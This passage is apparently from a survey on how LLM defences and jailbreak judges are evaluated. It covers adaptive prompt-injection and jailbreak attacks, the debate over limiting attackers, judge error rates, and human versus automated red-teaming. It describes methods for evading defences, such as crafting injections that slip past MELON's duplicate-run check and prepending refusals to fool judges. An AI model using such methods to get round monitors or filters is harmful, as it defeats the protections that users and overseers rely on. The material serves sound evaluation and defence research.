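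One of the 13 defences used a separate detector for each class of image to reject suspicious inputs. Its creators tested it with an adaptive attack meant to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker has to fool only one, and accuracy fell to 30%. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and reduced accuracy to 11%. Their attack ran once per class, so it may also have used more computation. But when they doubled the number of steps and added ten restarts, accuracy fell by only about one more percentage point, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the better objective.

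Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. This makes defences hard to compare, since each one faces a different attack. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a partial solution, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with no settings to tune, so every tester runs the same attack. On more than 50 classifiers, AutoAttack or a version that needs slightly more computation gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten points.

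Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. They also warned against judging an attack by its number of iterations. The most common attack at the time took fixed-size steps and stopped making progress after a few, so a tester could run 1,000 iterations and learn little more than from 50.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had more than 120 entries, each listing a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest anyone had found. The AutoAttack figure comes from the same test for every defence. The "best known" figure is closer to each defence's true weakness, but it also depends on how hard people have tried to break that defence.

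### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models forgot these lessons. Developers of new defences often tested them on old lists of attack texts, or ran general-purpose attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported results on 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

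They used three automated methods and ran a contest for human attackers. The first method, which they used against only one defence, followed the model's gradients. For the second, they gave a language model the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked, then trained it with reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier candidates after seeing the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

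For prompt injection, they mostly used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack text with the search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
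| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are filters. The standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test on that model would have given every defence a perfect score.

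Some defences lowered the success rate of the search. Spotlighting reduced it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, though it made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget to produce high rates on GPT-5 Mini as well, but didn't test this. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the extra budget would probably have to go into fresh runs. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

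The gap was most striking for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Its creators had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues got 5% with the standard text and 96% with the search. Half of the successful searches needed 37 queries or fewer.

This result shows that MetaSecAlign can be broken, but not how much adaptation contributed, because the standard text got one attempt per scenario and the search got up to 800. Measuring that would require a third test with 800 varied attempts that didn't depend on the target's responses, and the paper doesn't include one.

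MELON provides a cleaner comparison. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the tools' output. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this design. Given a full description, the attacking model quickly learned to write injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the rate rose to 95%. The target and the search method were the same, so the 19-point increase is a reasonable estimate of how much knowing the design helped, though results of this search vary a lot from run to run and a repeat might give a somewhat different figure. The result also weakens the claim that adaptation can't be automated, since a language model worked out the new strategy by itself once it had the description.

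Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They tested each defence on the benchmark its original paper used, with whichever attack seemed most likely to work. The 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, came from reinforcement learning on HarmBench, while the 71% against PIGuard came from the search on AgentDojo. The attackers also had different feedback. Against the filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might never see.

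Static attacks are still useful for showing that a defence fails. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences using 100 publicly available jailbreak texts and an attacker who didn't know which defence was in place. One defence, which looks for statistically unusual text such as the strings that GCG produces, flagged nothing in 3,000 records because the jailbreaks read like ordinary English. A better-informed attacker could use the same texts, so a defence that fails this test would also fail against that attacker, but passing the test doesn't rule out such a failure.

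### Should a test limit the attacker?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computation. Building on the case that Athalye and colleagues made in 2018, they argue that a defence has to work even if the attacker knows its design, and that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of the tester. If a few days on rented computers are enough to break a defence, a determined attacker can break it, and the tester should find that out. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if it takes more than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. A cluster of processors running for 24 hours is far below that level.

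Ehghaghi and colleagues agree that attackers may know the design, and that static tests can greatly overstate robustness. But they argue that real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the cost. A weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the result is worth, so a defender can succeed by making attacks expensive. They borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They say that evaluations should test whether an attack is feasible as well as whether it is possible.

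The two sides disagree most clearly about a defence that makes attacks take ten times as much effort. Athalye and colleagues wrote that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The other side holds that a tenfold increase is exactly what a defender should want. Whether the increase matters depends on how much effort an attack needed before it.

A tenfold increase in the cost of an attack will deter nobody if the attack originally cost one cent, but it might deter most people who would misuse the model if the attack originally cost $1,000. Athalye and colleagues' conclusion seems right for the attacks they were discussing, which take seconds.

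Nobody knows what the cheapest attack costs, which is a harder problem for the cost-based view. Testers can measure only the attacks they try, and a better attack may cost far less. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75% of goals in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. A random search through combinations of known techniques cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 1,000 candidates, it found 63 that were universal on Grok and 18 on Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, they found 385 and 231 among 500 candidates. If every candidate cost the same to test, the experts' guidance would have cut the cost per universal jailbreak by factors of about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini, not counting the experts' pay. Timm and colleagues also give minimum costs for models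 they didn't break, but those minimums apply only to an attacker who searches the way they did.

The same problem affects formulas for the budget needed per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per goal by the ASR to get the expected budget per success, then compares this figure with and without the defence. Suppose an attacker with at most 50 calls per goal uses nine on average against an undefended model and succeeds on 90% of goals, which is ten calls per success. With the defence, the same attack uses 40 calls on average and succeeds on 40% of goals, which is 100 calls per success, so the defence appears to multiply the calls needed by ten. An attacker who redesigns the attack might use 24 calls on average and succeed on 80% of goals. This attacker needs 30 calls per success, so the defence multiplies the calls needed by three at most.

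Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the failures that Nasr and colleagues exposed mainly to incomplete accounting of costs. The results on MELON and MetaSecAlign don't fit this explanation well. Knowledge of MELON's design raised the success rate under the same query limit, and half of the successful attacks on MetaSecAlign needed at most 37 queries. More careful accounting of a static test would not have revealed either weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their own attacks to particular defences, and they acknowledge that adapting them would probably lower their estimates of robustness.

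Each position suits a different claim. A developer who claims that a defence stops attackers in general should test the defence without artificially limiting the attacker, and a single successful attack refutes the claim. If the developer claims only that the defence deters criminals with $500 to spend, they need a cost estimate, which should come from the best adaptive attack that $500 can buy.

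### Defences that faced different attackers

Neither position makes it possible to compare defences that faced unequal attackers. Suppose defence X has an ASR of 90% against an informed attacker with 800 calls, and defence Y has an ASR of 5% against a fixed list of texts. For someone who wants defences tested against unlimited attackers, X has failed and Y has not been seriously tested. For someone who cares about the attacker's effort, the two rates don't show which defence takes more effort to break, because the attackers had different budgets and different levels of knowledge. MetaSecAlign also had a low ASR against fixed texts, but its ASR was higher when it was tested with the search.

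One way to equalise the attackers is to give every defence the same attack texts. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. But the test is still uneven if a developer has trained one of the defences on very similar texts.

The alternative is to give every attacker the same opportunity to adapt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacking model against each version of a target, with and without its defences. Each attacker gets about 19,200 attempts to learn from, so training effort is equal even though the final texts differ. The researchers chose that number by checking when attacks on the undefended targets stopped improving. An attacker facing a defence might need more attempts, and the comparison would then make the defence look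 better than it is.

Repeating such a test on a later model requires the same attacker, but researchers often keep their attacking models and code private to prevent misuse. The Google DeepMind team found only one public adaptive attack that it could rerun. That attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while a version of the team's own attacker succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries.

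## What counts as a success, and who decides

Even if two attackers have equal budgets and equal knowledge of a defence, their success rates still depend on the judge. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to write a letter to someone's employer making false accusations, and to email it. The table shows five things the agent might do and whether each would count under four definitions of success that researchers use:

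| What the agent does | No refusal phrase | Compliance | Specific and convincing answer | Completed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | no | no | no | no |
| Restates the request in other words | yes | no | no | no |
| Agrees, but writes one vague sentence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Apologises, then writes a detailed letter | no | yes | yes | no |
| Writes a detailed letter and emails it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

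If these were the results for five different goals, the ASR would be 60%, 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the definition. The first two definitions give the same rate even though they count different responses, so two judges can produce the same ASR and still disagree about which responses succeeded.

### From refusal phrases to completed actions

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I cannot". It counts a response as a success if it contains none of them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a judge of this kind with three experts on 100 responses. The phrase list accepted 53.2% of the responses that the experts considered failures. GPT-4, which scored each response from 1 to 10, accepted 4.8% of them. Both judges missed 13.2% of the real successes.

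A stricter definition requires the model to do what the attacker asked. HarmBench provides a classifier to check this, along with its list of requests. The classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to recognise whether a response carries out a given harmful behaviour.

But a model can comply and still be no help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 that came from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They found that the full responses were mostly vague or incoherent. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After converting both scales to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

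score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With the raw ratings s and c, this equals (1 − refused) × (s + c − 2) / 8. A response with ratings of 2 and 4 gets 0.5, and a refusal gets 0 whatever else it contains.

Some studies report the average score, and others report the ASR as the share of responses that score above a threshold such as 0.5. These can differ a lot. If every response scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the ASR is 0%. If half score 1 and half score 0, the average is still 0.5 but the ASR is 50%.

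Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with five people who rated 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that looks for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each scored them about 0.01 higher. The refusal-phrase judge also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people (a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT). One reason is that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable, so it stopped refusing but gave worse answers.

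A convincing answer can still be wrong, and whether that matters depends on the harm, so no single definition of success suits every attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the text of a harassing message is itself harmful, but someone who wants help with a dangerous activity needs correct information.

For agents, the natural definition of success is a completed malicious action. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that the strict check in AgentDojo requires the agent to carry out the attacker's goal with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failure. *Decision Hijacking* counts a success earlier, when the model selects the attacker's tool at the first decision that matters for security, although some of those tools would need further steps to do any harm.

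Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether success means diverting the agent or achieving the attacker's full goal. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites results from WASP, a test of web agents, in which injections diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the full goal in at most 16%. The diversion rate is relevant to a developer looking for weaknesses, while the completion rate is closer to the damage these particular agents would have done. An agent that is diverted but doesn't complete the attacker's goal may just lack the ability, and a more capable successor could complete it.

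Checks on actions can go wrong too. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's reported ASR fell from 62.8% to 0% after the researchers corrected their test. Many injections had never reached the model, and the scoring rule was too loose. In the corrected test, the model read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. Checks can also understate an attack's success. In the trials that *Render Before Reading* reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero with its default instructions, but the agent had often put off payments because the request lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification.

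### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters for jailbreaks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 requests from AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues published alongside GCG. The first judge was a list of refusal phrases. The second was the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, which learned from pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's instructions and counting scores above 0.5. These are the average rates over the three target models:

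| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example conversations | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

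Translation is the best attack according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when judged by refusal phrases, but in only four when judged by Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. When asked for the letter of false accusations, for example, the model returned a sentence describing such a letter. A response like that counts as a success by refusal phrases because it contains none, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

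The Qwen3 judge is clearly right about translation, but it isn't always the strictest of the three. It counted 56 successes for DeepInception, where the classifier counted none. Persuasion, which rewords requests using techniques such as appeals to authority, ranks seventh when success is scored by refusal phrases and first when it is scored by the Qwen3 judge.

That first place is somewhat suspect because the same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive requests and scored the results. On Vicuna it gave full marks on all 50 goals, which seems too generous, and nobody has independently checked its accuracy as a judge. Nguyen and colleagues also say that their scoring code needs checking, because the thesis behind the study omits the rescaling step from its formula.

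The attacks also had unequal budgets. Translation could draw four responses per goal, rewriting 25 and DeepInception one, so the table is better evidence about judges than about attacks. Even within a row, the phrase list counted a goal as a success if any response passed, while the classifier judged only the one response chosen by a separate scoring model.

A ranking can also reverse when the judge stays the same. The Qwen3 judge scored both Vicuna comparisons in which rewriting and DeepInception swapped ranks.

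In the experiment with 100 plain repeats on Llama 2, both the judge and the budget affected the ASR. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under refusal-phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. The 100% means only that every request drew at least one response without a listed phrase. The informal reading of about 42% suggests that much of the increase to 50% was real.

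### Requests that break no rule

Even if a judge applies its definition perfectly, the success rate can be misleading when the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in the political requests that Chu and colleagues used, and it extends to the rest of that list. With a single response to each unchanged request, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests "succeeded", depending on the model. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94% on some models. One adult content request included as harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

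Ambiguous requests also make success harder to judge. One request meant to test a rule on political campaigning asked whether the model could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, but didn't mention politics. Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request and offered to help. Counting that as a violation of the rule makes little sense.

Souly and colleagues found other flaws in popular lists. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so one topic makes up about 5% of a model's score. (Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests chosen to remove such near-duplicates.) Another list includes a question about whether the user's symptoms indicate cancer, without describing the symptoms. A third list includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have learned. MaliciousInstruct, the list used to compare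 Generation Exploitation with GCG, includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 readily answers.

Harmless requests in a test set make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless and every system answers them. System A complies with 5% of the 80 harmful requests and system B with 10%. The reported success rates are 24% and 28%, so B appears only slightly worse, although it complies with twice as many harmful requests.

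The 313 requests in the StrongREJECT list avoid most of these problems. They all fall into six categories that the major providers prohibit, and the leading models at the time refused them. A person with internet access could write an answer to each one within an hour, so a judge can tell whether a response is any good. But the list therefore leaves out requests that only an expert could answer, which are probably the most dangerous ones.

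### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate, the fraction of responses that really meet the definition. A judge makes two kinds of error, so its accuracy needs two numbers:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of real successes that the judge accepts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of failures that it wrongly accepts.

Out of all responses, the judge correctly accepts a fraction TPR × α and wrongly accepts a fraction FPR × (1 − α). With one attempt per goal, the expected rate is therefore

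expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The error rates from the check against three experts imply that the experts counted 38 of the 100 responses as successes. Judging by refusal phrases would give a success rate of 0.868 × 0.38 + 0.532 × 0.62, or 66%. Judging by GPT-4 would give 0.868 × 0.38 + 0.048 × 0.62, or 36%. GPT-4's figure is close to the experts' 38% partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which would not happen if the true rate were very different.

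Using the same judge for two systems doesn't remove the problem, since its error rates can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
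| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge accounts for the entire gap that makes System B look much less safe, and a larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

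A single overall accuracy figure for the judge Llama Guard would hide how much its agreement with people varies across models. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of responses from each of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.12 for Qwen3-8B, 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B.

If a tester knows both error rates for a particular system and attack, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

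α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system B, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. But someone has to label enough of each system's responses by hand to estimate the error rates.

### How accurate are current judges?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are real successes, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The last column follows from the published error rates:

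| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses would produce an ASR from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The chat models used as judges were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. Larger models with better instructions would probably miss fewer successes, so this range mainly shows how unreliable weak judges can be.

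The chat models were also easy to mislead. Gao added a sentence of refusal to the start of responses that a judge had correctly accepted, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This flipped between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts, compared with 0.4% of the classifier's. A target that habitually apologises before complying could therefore look much safer than it is. However, a short GCG search using the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts.

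Gao suggests multiplying the classifier's ASR by the classifier's precision. This removes false positives on the data used to measure the precision, but it doesn't transfer well to other systems, because precision depends on how many of the responses are really harmful, and a good defence reduces that number. The classifier's false positive rate on these responses was about 16%. If a system never complied and the classifier made errors at the same rate, the reported ASR would be 16% and the corrected figure 13%, but the true ASR would be zero. The correction also doesn't account for missed successes, as Gao acknowledges.

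Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives a more encouraging picture. Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of responses that people had labelled, and used the same language model for the five methods that needed one. The best was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. These are the results for four of the methods on the first set, which includes refusals, and the second, which doesn't:

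| Method | Accuracy, 400 responses with refusals | Accuracy, 330 responses without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 88.3% | not stated in the text |
| JailbreakBench | lowest overall agreement | 85.5% |

JailbreakBench's method gives a single overall verdict. Its accuracy on the second set was 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successes were real successes. Most responses in that set were failures, so a judge could get high accuracy largely by rejecting responses. Both sets may be biased, because each comes from the developers of one of the six methods. JADES did best on both, including the one its own developers didn't build.

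### Small errors and large budgets

Even a good judge can be too inaccurate for an attack with many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k failures is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For a system that never complies, the reported ASR@k would be:

| Attempts per goal | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
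|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

This is the same arithmetic that raised a 1% success rate to 98% over 392 attempts, except that here no attempt ever works. To keep the false ASR below 5% at 100 attempts, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Checking a judge on 400 failed responses can't establish that, because even if it made no mistakes on them, its real false positive rate could be as high as 0.75%.

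Missed successes, by contrast, lower the measured rate proportionally less as the number of attempts grows. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the judge never accepts a failure but misses half of the successes. The measured rate is 2.5% instead of 5% with one attempt, but 92% instead of 99% with 100 attempts, because the attacker often succeeds more than once on the same goal and the judge has to recognize only one of those successes. A judge that suits a single-attempt test may therefore be a poor choice for a test with a large budget.

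Real errors are probably not independent. If the 1% average comes entirely from 5% of the goals, where the judge wrongly accepts one response in five, the false ASR cannot exceed 5%. A good judge also rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success, so the false ASR grows more slowly when the target mostly refuses. How fast it grows in a particular test has to be measured.

Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5 3B, 30,000 for each of 400 goals. The HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% of them unsafe, and Granite labeled 4.4% unsafe. With so many responses per goal, only two goals had no success even under the HarmBench classifier. When a success required both judges to label the same response unsafe, 23 goals had none.

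### The coin-flip audit

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real attacks. They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, using GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, PAIR, Best-of-N and repeated plain requests. A StrongREJECT judge flagged responses as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or above counted as harmful. The labels measured compliance, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run.

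The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy varied with the attack and the target. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Another judge, JailJudge, did little better at ranking Llama's responses. The chance that it scored a harmful response above a harmless one was 64% for GCG and 48% for the version that learns from a judge.

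These results are lower than the accuracies around 90% partly because the responses were much harder to judge. Every one had already passed the StrongREJECT judge, which removed the obvious refusals. A judge that was right about all of 900 refusals but only 57% of 100 doubtful responses would be 96% accurate overall. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since judges also did well on Mu's set without refusals, but "coin flip" applies only to doubtful responses. The audit also can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

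The paper also reports its main result inconsistently. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5. If so, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT accepted were failures. Correcting a reported ASR of 90% would give about 20% if StrongREJECT's precision is 22%, and about 70% if it is 78%.

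Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks on Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, which gives the judge far more chances to make a mistake than the other attacks do.

The corrected figure may be too low, though, because multiplying by precision assumes one accepted response per goal. If an attacker collects ten, each with an independent 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 92%. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. The result doesn't undermine the 78% that Hughes and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because people checked the successes in that study.

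### Repeated verdicts and panels

A language model used as a judge may also judge the same response harmful once and harmless the next time if its temperature is above zero. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this with four attacks, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard. They counted a success only if the judge returned the same harmful verdict every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. At a judge temperature of zero, the ASR didn't change, so the drop came from randomness in the judge.

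The largest effect was for Crescendo with ten verdicts. Its ASR fell from 86% at a judge temperature of zero to 32% at a temperature of one. The paper's summary describes this as a higher temperature inflating the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but the results show the ten-verdict rate falling by that amount.

Some of the successes lost in a drop like this may have been real. If the judge accepts a truly harmful response 90% of the time, the chance of ten acceptances in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Requiring unanimity therefore removes real successes along with those the judge accepted by chance. A majority vote would also reduce the noise, with less bias towards rejection. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

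The reported rates are uncertain. The main text describes a test set of ten prompts, but the appendix gives margins of error for 1,000 prompts with five runs each. The rates are all even percentages, which is what ten prompts with five runs each would produce. With 50 results, the 95% confidence interval around 86% runs from about 74% to 93%, and it would be wider because the runs share the same ten prompts. A drop of 54 points is too large to be noise, but the smaller differences may be noise.

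Using several different judges is another way to reduce errors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used one fast judge to guide the attacks and a separate panel to confirm the results. The panel had five models from five companies, and at least four had to agree. Separating the two roles matters because an attack that searches for a high score may find responses that the guiding judge rates highly but that are not harmful. An earlier panel of three worked badly because one member confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it judged, and so added almost nothing.

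A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which their four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

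## Comparing human and automated attackers

When researchers compare people with automated attacks, the human success rate depends on how many people it combines. Suppose 300 people attack the same goal, each with a 1% chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An automated attack with a 50% success rate would look far stronger than the average person but much weaker than the group.

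"The human attacker" can therefore mean at least three things. Suppose there are m people, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance that person j achieves goal i within their available time and attempts.

- The average entrant's rate is the average of pᵢⱼ over all people and goals.
- The best individual's rate is the highest average that any one person has over the goals.
- The crowd's rate is the average over goals of 1 − (1 − pᵢ₁)(1 − pᵢ₂) … (1 − pᵢₘ), which counts a goal as achieved if anyone achieves it.

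Here are three invented contests with 300 people each and the same average:

| Contest | Average entrant | Best individual | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 1% chance on every goal | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Ten experts have a 30% chance on every goal, and the rest have none | 1% | 30% | 97% |
| Everyone has a 20% chance on 5% of the goals and none on the others | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The crowd in the last row does badly because its members all fail on the same goals, so adding people barely helps.

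The right figure depends on the threat. A developer worried about ordinary users testing the limits would want the average rate, while one who expects a single skilled criminal would want the best individual's rate. The crowd's rate fits a popular product whose attackers share what works, since they can all reuse one attacker's success. The best individual's measured rate is also partly luck. If three equally skilled people each have a 50% chance on each of 29 goals, the highest of their three scores will average about 58%.

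### Experts with half an hour each

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, which runs commercial red-teaming projects, compared hired experts with automated jailbreaks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They used 240 HarmBench requests and several defences built on Llama 3 8B. Most of the experts had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

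One red teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer from the model through a chat window. If the attempt was only partly successful, a second person started from scratch. A reviewer checked any full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried. Three people could therefore spend a combined 90 minutes on one goal.

The automated side had six attacks, including GCG and PAIR, all at HarmBench's default settings. Li and colleagues also combined the six, counting a goal as achieved if any of them achieved it:

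| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |

RR and LAT work on the model's internal representations, while DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Against these three defenses, the human success rates were 43, 65 and 20 percentage points higher than those of the combined automated attacks. Combining the automated attacks was sensible because the human figure also pools several attackers, and doing so nearly doubled the automated success rate against DERTA.

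The two sides still worked under very different limits. The red teamers had a time limit but no message limit, and could choose among three temperature settings. They could also hold a conversation, whereas every automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. However, GCG and one other attack could use the model's weights, which the red teamers never saw.

About 92% of the successful human conversations took more than one turn. If that share was similar for each defence, counting only the one-turn successes would give human success rates of roughly 4%, 6% and 7%, below the combined automated rate on all three defences. People had no reason to hurry, so these figures aren't a fair estimate of what they can do in one message. But being able to hold a conversation probably accounts for much of their lead over the automated attacks.

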